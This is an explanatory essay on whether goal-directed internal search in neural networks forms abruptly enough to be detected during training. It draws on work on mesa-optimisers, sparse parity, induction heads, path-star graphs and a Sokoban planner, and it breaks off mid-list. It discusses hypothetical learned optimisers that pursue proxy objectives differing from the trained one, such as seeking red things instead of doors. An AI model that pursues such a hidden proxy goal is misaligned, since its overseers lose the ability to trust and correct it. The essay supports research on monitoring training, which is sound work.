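# Must goal-directed search inside a neural network form through a detectable transition in training?

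## What internal search is, and what counts as a transition in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, which are set by training. The programmers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. Gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. (In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting, training maximises a reward instead.) The sequence of states the network passes through is its training trajectory. Engineers usually save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, which researchers can later examine and compare.

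Training produces the procedure that a neural network runs, without anyone writing it. In some networks, that procedure seems to include a kind of search, in which the network represents possible actions, compares their consequences, and acts on the best one. This search might form all at once, in a way that someone monitoring training could notice, or it might form gradually. There are arguments for both answers, but assessing them requires definitions of "search" and "all at once", because each term has several meanings.

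The answer matters for showing that a trained predictor has no goals, as the Scientist AI proposal for a purely predictive system requires. If search must form through a visible jump, then a training record without jumps is evidence that no search formed, but such a record proves little if search can form smoothly.

### Search and heuristics

Internal search is a computation inside a network that forms candidate actions or plans, predicts and evaluates the outcome of each, and uses the best one to guide the output. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a recognised situation directly to a response without comparing alternatives.

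Suppose a maze has a fork near the entrance, where the left corridor reaches the exit in five steps and the right one in nine. One network has stored the rule "at this fork, go left". Another represents both corridors, works out their lengths, compares them, and goes left. The two networks behave identically until the left corridor is walled off. Then the network with the stored rule walks into the wall, while the searching network goes right, provided that its prediction step registers the new wall. Even this test is not conclusive, because a network with one more stored rule ("if left is blocked, go right") would pass it too. A large enough stock of rules can imitate search on any finite set of mazes, so telling the two apart eventually requires examining the network's internal computation.

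Search is goal-directed when its evaluation step ranks some outcomes in the world above others. A text predictor might search without a goal in this sense. It could draft several continuations, estimate how well each fits the preceding text, and use the best-fitting draft to guide its output, without evaluating outcomes in the world.

Why would training ever produce search, if rules can do the job? Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give two reasons. One is brevity. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of description, and a general path-finding procedure takes little, so a training process biased towards short programs might find the general procedure even if it only ever saw one maze. The other is variety, for which they offer a toy model. Suppose the network faces N situations that each need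 a different policy. Training has a total budget P of "optimisation power", measured by how many times it can halve the set of options. Building a network that does x units of search for itself costs f(x) of that budget. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it meets. The total per situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

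One more unit of search subtracts f′(x)/N and adds 1, so it gives a net gain whenever f′(x) is smaller than N. With three mazes, stored rules do better unless search is very easy to build, but with a million mazes, search does better almost regardless of how hard it is to build. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The model also compares only finished networks and gives no information about the order in which training would build the parts.

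### Two definitions, one strict and one testable

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They coined the term mesa-optimiser for a network that training has turned into an optimiser. Its internal objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on. The definition depends on internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search.

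This definition is demanding and hard to apply. The paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "explicitly". For example, it is unclear whether a network would meet the definition if it ranked routes by a quantity spread across thousands of activations (the internal numbers it computes for a given input).

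In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning in a way they can test on an actual network, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They say a network plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit model of the environment, but this one lets the network predict consequences by any method.

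Each criterion has its own kind of evidence. A probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations, can show that the network represents its own future moves. Reading out those moves repeatedly while the network computes can show it replacing bad plans with better ones. Researchers can test whether a plan causes the behaviour by writing a different plan into the activations and checking whether the behaviour follows it. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three, since it consists largely of examples in which the network appears to drop an unworkable route, while the causal tests yield success rates against a baseline.

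The criteria are also looser than the four-part account of search. A network could meet them by planning a single route, detecting an obstacle and revising the route, without ever representing two routes at once. Showing that a network selects between candidates requires further, direct evidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) provides some by describing a winner-takes-all mechanism that chooses between two paths in a Sokoban network.

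Whether search appears to form through a transition depends partly on how search is defined. Suppose the four parts of a search procedure develop one after another, each at the same steady rate: candidate generation by training step 20,000, prediction by 40,000, evaluation by 60,000 and selection by 80,000. A researcher who requires all four parts to work fully will find no search at step 79,000 and search at step 80,000, while one who scores each part from 0 to 1 and averages the scores will find a steady increase in the same network. The strict definition makes a gradual process look sudden because it counts search as present only once the last part is complete.

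The strict definition can still be useful. If only a complete search procedure is dangerous, the moment of completion is the one that matters. But an abrupt start that follows from the definition is not evidence that training itself changed abruptly, and measurements at step 80,000 might show nothing unusual.

Partial cases occur in practice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a language model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word later and to produce a context that fits it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires an early representation that causally shapes every word leading up to the planned one. One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because "accountant"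 is coming. They examined the internals of five sizes of Qwen-3, an open model family, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an" where it belonged. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but they too contained features for the planned word. Multiplying the activity of those features by five on the failed examples sharply improved performance on "an". Hanna and Ameisen describe these mechanisms as "nascent".

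A pass-or-fail test of the task would have missed them. But these are separate, fully trained models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run, so they show that half-working planning can exist, but not whether a model passes through it during training. Holding one word ready is also different from comparing several, so what Hanna and Ameisen found has at most some of the parts of search.

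### Three events that "search emerged" can describe

A claim that search emerged at some point in training could mean that the network became able to produce and compare candidates, that this ability began to drive its behaviour, or that the step that evaluates candidates acquired its present objective, perhaps replacing an earlier one. These events may happen far apart in training, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

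Work on rhyme shows most clearly that a model can have information without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and studied the models' activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe could identify the coming rhyme from these activations. Ma and Rui then replaced them with activations from a run aimed at a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the output to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer, averaged over five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, because they kept using the rhyme word itself ("fright" in the example).

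Ma and Rui also suggest that the probes may succeed because the line break accumulates information about the rhyme word that nothing downstream uses. In that case, the probe found a by-product rather than a planning mechanism. Either way, a probe may start to succeed at a different point in training from when behaviour starts to depend on the information it reads.

A network's objective can also change separately from the procedure it uses to search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded in training for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek either doors or red things, and its training performance would be the same. If it had a complete route-finding procedure that scored routes by whether they ended at something red, further training with blue doors could change the scoring and leave the route-finding alone. Hubinger and colleagues expect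 something like this order of events. They argue that a network may first become competent at pursuing a stand-in for the training objective and come to pursue the real one later, if at all, because gradient descent improves each part given the parts that already exist. Their argument is informal, and they report no experiment.

In a small experiment, an agent's apparent goal changed during training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and placed it at random in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way when it could. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese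 wherever it was. The experiment does not establish that the mouse was searching for either the corner or the cheese, because a set of heuristics could produce the same movements. It shows a change in the target of the mouse's behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a change in an internal objective.

### Three readings of "transition"

In the same experiment, Elliott and colleagues define transitions in terms of performance. A phase is a period in which regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, stays roughly constant, and a phase transition is the relatively rapid change between two phases.

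They also tracked the local learning coefficient, which is meant to reflect the network's internal complexity and which they estimate from the geometry of the regret function around the current weights. When regret dropped, the coefficient rose sharply, so performance and internal structure changed abruptly together. In the last phase of every run, however, the coefficient drifted downwards while the mouse's behaviour and its regret barely changed. A network can therefore reorganise itself internally with little change in performance, and here it did so gradually. Whether internal structure changes abruptly must therefore be measured separately from performance.

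A developmental transition is a change in a network's structure or behaviour that takes up a small part of training compared with the periods before and after it. Abruptness in this sense depends on the length of the run. A change that lasts two million steps looks abrupt in a run of 250 million, where it takes up 0.8% of training, but gradual in a run of five million, where it takes up 40%. The spacing of checkpoints also affects how abrupt a change looks. If a copy is saved every million steps, any change that takes less time than that will look instantaneous.

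"Phase transition" has a stricter meaning in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics from which Elliott and colleagues borrow. The theory describes a spread of probability over all possible settings of the weights, and how that spread shifts as data accumulate. After n episodes, each region of settings has a score of roughly

nG + λ log n,

where G is its regret and λ its learning coefficient, and the region with the lowest score holds most of the probability. While n is small, a simple solution with high regret can win. As n grows the regret term takes over, and the probability moves to a more complex solution with lower regret. The switch comes where n / log n equals the gap in λ divided by the gap in G. With gaps of 10 and 0.01, for example, that is at about 9,100 episodes. The move is fast because probability depends exponentially on the score.

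An actual training run, though, is a single setting of the weights changing over time, not a probability distribution over settings. Elliott and colleagues treat the exact relation between the two as an open problem and use the theory as a source of predictions to test. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a July 2023 research agenda that proposes to understand networks by following their phase transitions one at a time, acknowledges the gap with an analogy from physics. One training run is like one particle, and it makes no sense to speak of a phase transition in an individual particle. The agenda nonetheless conjectures that most of what researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the theory's sense.

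The agenda's working hypothesis is that not all the knowledge and computation in a trained network emerges in phase transitions, but that "enough emerges this way to make phase transitions a valid organizing principle for interpretability". The agenda also lists ways it could fail. Only a small fraction of the important structures may form in transitions, with nearly everything else building up gradually, or transitions may happen so constantly, somewhere in the weights, that nobody can sort the important ones from the rest. The ideal outcome it describes is to detect a dangerous capability as it forms and stop the training run.

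The hypothesis alone doesn't justify that hope, because "enough" structure could form in transitions while search forms gradually. Whether search forms gradually depends largely on how much one piece of a search procedure can lower the loss before the other pieces exist.

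## Why parts that only work together should be learned abruptly

Suppose that training has so far given a maze-running network only one part of a search procedure, the part that compares predicted results. It has no results to compare, and nothing later in the network reads its verdict, so it makes no difference to which way the network turns. It therefore makes no difference to the loss either, and gradient descent does nothing to improve it. The other parts are in the same position. This is the coordination argument for expecting search to appear abruptly:

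1. Search needs several parts: candidate generation, prediction, evaluation and selection.
2. No part lowers the loss until the others exist.
3. Gradient descent changes a weight only as far as the change lowers the loss now. It cannot build a part because the part will be useful later.
4. So training makes almost no headway on search for a long time. Once rough versions of all the parts exist, each improvement to one makes improvements to the others more valuable, and the whole procedure forms quickly.

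Taken literally, the premises imply that search would never form, because if each part were worth exactly nothing without the others, training would have no gradient towards any of them. The jump requires that improving a part brings at least a tiny gain. Random starting weights can make this possible, because an untrained network computes faint, very bad versions of many things at once, possibly including all the parts of a search procedure.

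Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum made a similar argument in 2022 about circuits in general rather than search. A circuit is a group of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. They conjectured that any circuit in which one component works on the output of another forms through a phase change, their term for a plateau followed by rapid improvement. While both components work poorly, improving either one barely affects the loss. As each improves, the gradient on the other grows.

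From this, Nanda and Lieberum conjectured more broadly that phase changes are everywhere in large networks, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small phase changes at different times. This depends on the smaller conjecture and on the assumption that composed circuits account for most of what a network does. They labelled both conjectures as speculation, but had some evidence from toy tasks. When they trained a small network to add five-digit numbers, the loss on each digit of the answer dropped sharply at a different time. This shows that one loss curve can hide several sudden drops, but not whether composition caused them.

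### A model with one weight per part

A very small model is enough to check that the conclusion follows from the premises. Let the output of a network be the product of k weights, one for each part, and let the correct output be 1. If any weight is zero then the output is zero, however good the others are. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient descent moves each weight at the rate

(product of the other weights) × (1 − output).

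The first factor is the coordination argument in algebra: each part improves at a speed proportional to how well the others already work. If all the weights start equal, they stay equal, and each one follows

dw/dt = w^(k−1) (1 − w^k).

Suppose that every weight starts at 0.1. Solving the equation gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Number of parts (k) | Output at the start | Wait until output reaches 10% of target | Rise from 10% to 90% |
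|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 48.6 | 1.8 |

The rise takes about two units of time in every case, but the wait beforehand grows steeply with the number of parts. With four parts, the rise takes up less than 4% of the time needed to reach 90%, which is abrupt enough to count as a developmental transition. With two parts, it takes up about two thirds of that time, so two parts that are useless alone can be learned without anything that looks like a jump.

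The wait also depends on the starting weights. For k = 4, the time needed to get from a starting weight w₀ to a weight w is 1/(2w₀²) − 1/(2w²), plus a correction that stays below 1 until the output passes 90%. At w₀ = 0.1 the first term is 50, which is nearly the whole wait. Halving the starting weights to 0.05 lengthens the wait to about 199 units. In the two-part model, the same change lengthens it only from 1.2 to 1.9. If two or more weights start at exactly zero, none of the weights change during training.

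The weights grow during the wait, but mostly near the end. In the four-part model, each weight has to grow from 0.1 to 0.56 before the output reaches 10%. It is only at 0.14 halfway through the wait and 0.28 nine tenths of the way through. Tracking the weights would therefore reveal the change only a little earlier than tracking the output.

The model also predicts that supplying finished parts shortens the wait. If one of the four weights is fixed at 1, the remaining three obey the three-part equation, and the wait falls from about 49 units to 8. Fixing a second weight reduces it to 1.2. With a third fixed, there is no wait, and the last weight approaches the target smoothly.

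Deep learning theorists have already studied models of this family. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) represent each skill as a separate component of a multilinear model, which multiplies its parameters together. They derive exact expressions for when new skills emerge.

The product model has one task, no noise and no rival way to lower the loss, such as a heuristic that already handles most mazes. Real weights also start at different sizes and with random signs, and a wrong sign lengthens the wait because some weight must first shrink to zero and cross it. More importantly, the model assumes that no part helps alone. The jump follows from that assumption, but the model gives no evidence that the assumption holds for search. If each part lowers the loss even modestly on its own, the wait can be considerably shorter.

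### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is a well-studied task in which, by construction, the parts only work together. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on it in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label is whether the number of ones in k secret positions is even or odd. The network has to work out which positions determine the label.

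With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess with only two positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit flips the label half of the time. A guess with all three wrong does equally badly, so someone trying the triples one by one would get no hint of being close.

Barak and colleagues tested fifteen main network configurations on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions. The configurations included ordinary two-layer networks of several widths, single neurons with an oscillating response, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. Each configuration had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In almost all configurations, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

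Although partly correct guesses bring no improvement, Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that gradient descent found the positions by random search. A random search is most likely to succeed on its very first step, but they saw no successes near the start across a million runs. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different data, the loss curves were much alike, so the wait depended mainly on the starting weights rather than on chance events during training. They also found that the weights moved gradually further from their starting values throughout the plateau.

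According to Barak and colleagues, adjusting a network differs from guessing a set of positions because a neuron that adds up all n bits and applies a threshold responds very slightly to every combination of bits, including the right one. The loss therefore slopes a little more steeply for the weights on the secret positions than for the rest. In the case they work out in full, this difference is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), where k is the number of secret positions, so with 30 bits each additional secret position makes it about five and a half times smaller. Gradient descent amplifies the difference from the first step, long before it affects the error.

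So the premise that no part lowers the loss alone needs the weaker reading even in this task, which seems designed to satisfy it. No partial guess lowers the loss, but the network never makes one. It starts with a faint mixture of every guess, and training strengthens the right one.

Barak and colleagues proved that the plateau must occur in one idealised network. The network multiplies k weighted sums, each taken over its own share of the bits. The gradient on the important weight in each sum is the product of the important weights in the other sums, which is the same feedback as in the product model. With three or more secret positions, the share of training time that the network spends at 49% error or worse approaches 100% as the strings get longer. The theorem does not cover two positions, which is consistent with the short wait for two parts in the table above.

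They also trained a deeper network on the task. Training its layers one at a time gave accuracy no better than chance, while training them all together brought it close to perfect. Gradient descent can evidently build parts that are useless on their own, as long as it trains them all at once.

Two-layer networks with a polynomial response and a width of 100 or 1,000 units had no plateau, which complicates the coordination argument. Their error fell in roughly a straight line from the beginning, even though the task was the same and still gave no credit for partial guesses. The shape of the learning curve therefore depends on the architecture as well as on whether the task rewards partial solutions.

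When a network learns several parity tasks, the jumps can come one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) calls this a "Domino effect" and describes two causes: some tasks carry more weight in training, or later tasks depend on earlier ones. This fits the conjecture that a long learning curve contains many smaller jumps, at least when the skills are as separable as parity tasks.

### Induction heads

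Parity is an artificial problem, but researchers have also looked for the same pattern in circuits that matter for language. The standard example is the induction head, which occurs in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and components called attention heads move information between token positions. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text has contained A B C and the latest tokens are A B, it predicts C.

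Olsson and colleagues worked out how it does this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In the most basic form, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". The induction head compares the current token, B, with these records, finds the match at C, and copies C to the output. Each head depends on the other, because the induction head needs the records to find a match and nothing else uses the records for this purpose.

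*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, restates the finding that induction heads appear abruptly in training, at about the time when models sharply improve at using earlier text to predict later text. This timing alone shows only that a two-part circuit and a jump coincide. The previous-token head might have formed earlier because it was useful for something else, and the induction head might have formed later and used its output. Nanda and Lieberum ruled this out in a small transformer by training it on random tokens in which one stretch repeats. In random text the previous token carries no information about the next one, so a previous-token head cannot lower the loss alone. The circuit still formed, and the loss fell abruptly.

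Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, went further and intervened in training. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences. Each sequence showed two images of written characters with different labels, then repeated one of the images, and the network had to give its label. They assigned the labels at random in every sequence, from five possible labels, so the network could not memorise them and had to look back. At first the network settled at 50% accuracy, having learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence. After a plateau it jumped to 99.99%.

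Their method, which they call clamping, forces chosen activations to take the values that a finished component would produce, from the first step of training onwards. The rest of the network then learns as if that component had always been there. They applied it to a version of the network with a single active head in the second layer, and got these results:

| What they supplied | What was left to learn | How the loss fell |
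|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The first layer's attention to the previous token | Copying that token forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same shape |
| The whole first layer | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | The first layer, matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
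| The first layer and copying the label | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |

From this, Singh and colleagues identify three interacting subcircuits: the first layer, which records each previous token; the matching step; and the step that copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

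The pattern is close to what the product model predicts. Singh and colleagues use a similar model with three factors, extending an earlier one by Jermyn and Shlegeris. Fixing one factor at its final value speeds up learning but leaves a plateau, and fixing two makes the loss fall smoothly. In their experiment, removing the interaction between unfinished parts also removed the jump. This is good evidence for the last step of the coordination argument, that the interaction causes the jump.

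Adding more kinds of character or more labels to the training data also delayed the jump. With more kinds of character, the matching step took longer to learn but copying did not, and with more labels, copying took longer but matching did not.

The experiment gives weaker support to the premise that the parts are worthless alone. Before the plateau, the network had already improved from 20% accuracy, which is chance with five labels, to 50%. The first-layer heads that became part of the induction circuit also directly helped lower the loss early in training, in some other way, and later stopped doing so.

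Spare capacity also sped up learning. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, most of which became induction heads to some degree. Any one of them could learn the task with the other seven switched off, but took longer. More heads mean more rough versions of each part at the start, and the product model is very sensitive to how rough the parts are.

### Plateaus with a single bottleneck

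Later work on plateaus in transformers complicates the idea that the parts play equal roles and that each is held back until the others are learned. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained very small transformers on simple arithmetic. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and outputs 16 more. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. To get a sum right, the network has to attend to the correct pair and add them correctly modulo 17, so the task has at least two parts that look useless alone.

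The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network already got the first output right, since this only requires copying, but it tended to repeat the same token in the rest of its answer. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved. Attention also affected the length of the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training made the network learn faster, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

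They also ran an experiment like Singh's, supplying a finished part and training the rest from scratch. Training showed no significant plateau when they supplied the finished attention weights together with the embeddings (the layer that turns tokens into numbers). The plateau remained when they supplied the finished feedforward layer, which does much of the combining. Supplying the finished embeddings and output layer made little difference either.

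In the product model, supplying any one part shortens the wait equally, but in this network nearly all the benefit came from one part. The plateau therefore seems to reflect how long the slowest part took to learn more than the parts' dependence on one another. Learning could still require coordination inside the attention layer, since its scores come from multiplying two learned matrices. But a plateau followed by a drop does not by itself show that several parts had to develop together.

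Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition, one symptom of the plateau, early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models. Experiments on what causes the plateau have so far used only small models.

### Tasks where the jump never comes

The coordination argument doesn't guarantee that a network will ever learn its task, although every network described so far eventually did. In the product model, ten parts that start at 0.1 would take about 12.5 million units of time to learn, about 250,000 times as long as four parts, and any actual training run would end first. Training on a task that gives no credit for partial solutions might therefore never produce search, rather than produce it in a late jump.

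The clearest example is the path-star task from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which requires looking ahead. In a path-star graph, several arms lead outwards from a central node, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections and the names of the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because the network can choose the correct arm only by tracing the connections through to the goal. After that, each node has exactly one onward connection.

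During standard training, a language model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, even if it would have got them wrong itself. On this task, those tokens reveal most of the answer. To predict the third node, the network only has to look up which connection leaves the second, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the network has learned the cheat, only predicting the first step still trains it to look ahead.

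That pressure gives almost no guidance. Tracing an arm of length l takes l operations in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the final answer arbitrary. If the network has c candidate operations for each step, there are c^l combinations, and only one reduces the loss. With ten candidates and five steps, that is one in 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this an "all-or-nothing" loss and argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from it grows exponentially with l.

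Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer and a recurrent network called Mamba, both trained from scratch, and a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. The networks perfectly fitted training sets of up to 200,000 examples, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as picking an arm at random would, which is 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers started them down a random arm, the networks nearly always followed it correctly to its end, which confirms that they had learned the cheat. The researchers also trained the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to check for a late jump, and found none.

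These results fit the premise that gradient descent follows only immediate improvements in the loss. The cheat reduced the loss at once, so the networks learned it first, which removed most of the signal that might have led them to look ahead. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even models trained from scratch learned the task, because every step was then a simple lookup. In another variant, they hid the correct earlier tokens during training. Most models then failed even to fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs the models succeeded, and they got the later nodes right before the earlier ones. These models seem to have learned the path backwards from the goal, one learnable step at a time.

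The backwards route also limits what path-star graphs can show about search. A network could solve the task by generating every arm and picking the one that ends at the goal, which would be internal search. It could also start at the goal and follow the connections back to the start, without comparing arms. The experiments therefore show how hard it can be to learn to look ahead, which a network can do without search.

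Several later papers disagree about why the networks fail. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) supports the original account with a theorem that once the cheat is perfect, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning full (not sparse) parity functions. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the task becomes trivial if the model can look ahead to the end of each arm, because it can match the goal there and then apply the cheat in reverse. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes the failure to how the task is constructed, since only one label in each example supports path-finding and all the others train the network to look up single connections. It argues that the cheat can be avoided in various ways, and that the network can learn the task without avoiding it if other aspects of the supervision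 change.

If this last account is right, the failure comes from one particular training signal, not from a general limit on next-token prediction. Changing the signal can help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares six training objectives on the same eight-layer transformer, including predicting the next four tokens directly. On graphs with five arms of length five, only the model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on new examples.

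Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) note in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* that neuroscience experiments often begin by training animals on the components of a task, and that this can determine whether the animals learn the full task quickly, slowly or not at all. Training on the components gives the animals partial credit, which they would not get from the full task alone.

None of these experiments involved a network known to search, and they don't show that the parts of search are useless alone, which is the premise the case for abrupt search depends on most. In sparse parity and in Nanda and Lieberum's random sequences, the parts are useless alone because the researchers designed the data that way. In mazes, games and ordinary text, the parts of search may be useful alone. For example, a network that can predict where a corridor leads might use the prediction to avoid dead ends long before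 it can compare two routes. Prediction would then lower the loss without the other parts.

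## How search could be built step by step from heuristics

The coordination argument assumes that there is no useful order for adding the parts of search. Training could add four parts in 24 orders. If even one of those orders lowers the loss with every addition, gradient descent can build search one part at a time. Each later part only has to be useful to a network that already has the earlier ones.

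### One order that could work

Sokoban illustrates a plausible order for these steps. The player moves around a small grid and must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner is not a target.

A network could begin by learning to recognise good positions. Reinforcement learning often trains a network to predict its future reward as well as choose its next move, and penalises prediction errors. Detecting that a box is stuck in a corner improves the prediction, which lowers the loss even if the network's moves stay the same.

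The network could then learn to predict the result of a single push. Since it can already recognise a lost position, it can now avoid a push that would create one. It considers each move without comparing it to others, but it loses fewer levels.

The network could next learn to compare pushes. Suppose two pushes both look safe and the network has been choosing between them at random, so it picks the better one half the time. If it uses its evaluation to compare them, and the evaluation ranks such pairs correctly 55% of the time, it will pick the better push 55% of the time. With an evaluation that is right 60% of the time, this rises to 60%. Comparison therefore helps as soon as the evaluation is slightly better than chance.

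Finally, the network could look further ahead by applying its prediction step to positions it has already predicted. Errors accumulate with each step. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, a chain of two is right 81% of the time and a chain of five 59%. Looking two moves ahead may therefore help when looking five moves ahead does not, and the useful depth grows as the predictions improve.

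A network that compares two pushes by their predicted results meets the definition of internal search, even though it looks only one move ahead. If search develops this way, it first appears in a weak form that barely changes the score and becomes powerful later.

A weakness of this account is that good heuristics reduce the gain from each addition. If stored rules already choose correctly at 95% of decisions, comparison can improve only the other 5%. Something similar happened in the path-star experiments, where a simple lookup rule hindered learning to look ahead. Heuristics can lead to search or take its place, depending on how many errors they leave for search to correct.

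### Partial credit in the product model

In the product model, four parts that are useless alone start at 0.1 and take about 49 units of time to bring the output to 10% of its target. Suppose that each part also has a small job of its own, which it does best when its weight is 1. This adds a loss of (c/2)(1 − w)² for each part, where c sets how much the separate job matters compared with the joint one. Each weight then follows

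dw/dt = w³(1 − w⁴) + c(1 − w).

With c = 0.1, the separate job dominates at the start. It contributes 0.09 to the growth rate, while the joint job contributes 0.001. Solving the equation numerically gives these times:

| Partial credit (c) | Wait until output reaches 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 10% |
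| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 28% |

Partial credit removes most of the wait and hardly affects the rise. Even a separate job that is only a hundredth as important as the joint one cuts the wait by two thirds. With c = 0.1, the curve still starts flat and then climbs, but the climb takes up more than a quarter of the time, so it is hard to call it a developmental transition.

The result depends on the separate job needing the same version of the part as search does. Suppose instead that the separate job needs only a rough version and is done best at w = 0.3, so the extra term becomes c(0.3 − w). With c = 0.1, the wait is about 15 units, still much shorter than 49. With c = 1, however, all four weights get stuck at about 0.34, and the output never passes 1.3% of its target. A strong incentive to do a simpler job well can keep a part at the level that suits that job. For example, a network that needs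 to predict only one step ahead for its forecasts might never develop predictions accurate enough to chain together.

### Smooth parts with a steep result

A network's success rate on whole plans can rise steeply even when its success rate on each step improves gradually. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the network completes the plan 12% of the time (0.90^20). At 95% per step it completes the plan 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

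Suppose the reliability of each step in the plan rises steadily from 80% to 100%, by one percentage point per thousand training steps. The network completes 1% of its plans at the start, 12% after 10,000 training steps and 36% after 15,000. Almost two thirds of the total improvement comes in the last quarter of the period, even though the reliability of each step rises at a constant rate. Someone who counted only completed plans would see planning appear late and improve quickly.

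Real failures are not independent, and a network that can correct its mistakes would have a flatter curve. Even so, a steep rise in the number of solved puzzles is weak evidence that the parts of a planner formed at the same time.

### How a Sokoban network plans

The order described above is only a possibility. Knowing how an actual planner works helps us judge whether it could have developed this way. In *Interpreting learned search* (also released as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban.

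The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations from one pass to the next. It has three layers and runs them three times for each move. It trained for two billion moves on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 0.1 for every move. Nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

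The network stores its activations in 96 channels. Each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them hold the plan, and call these path channels. A high number in a "box down" channel, for example, means the network is going to push a box down from that square. A planned route is a trail of high numbers across neighbouring squares. When the researchers wiped what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping it from 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

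The network builds and chooses its routes as follows:

1. **Starting.** Filters that read the board write short pieces of trail that lead away from each box and towards each target.
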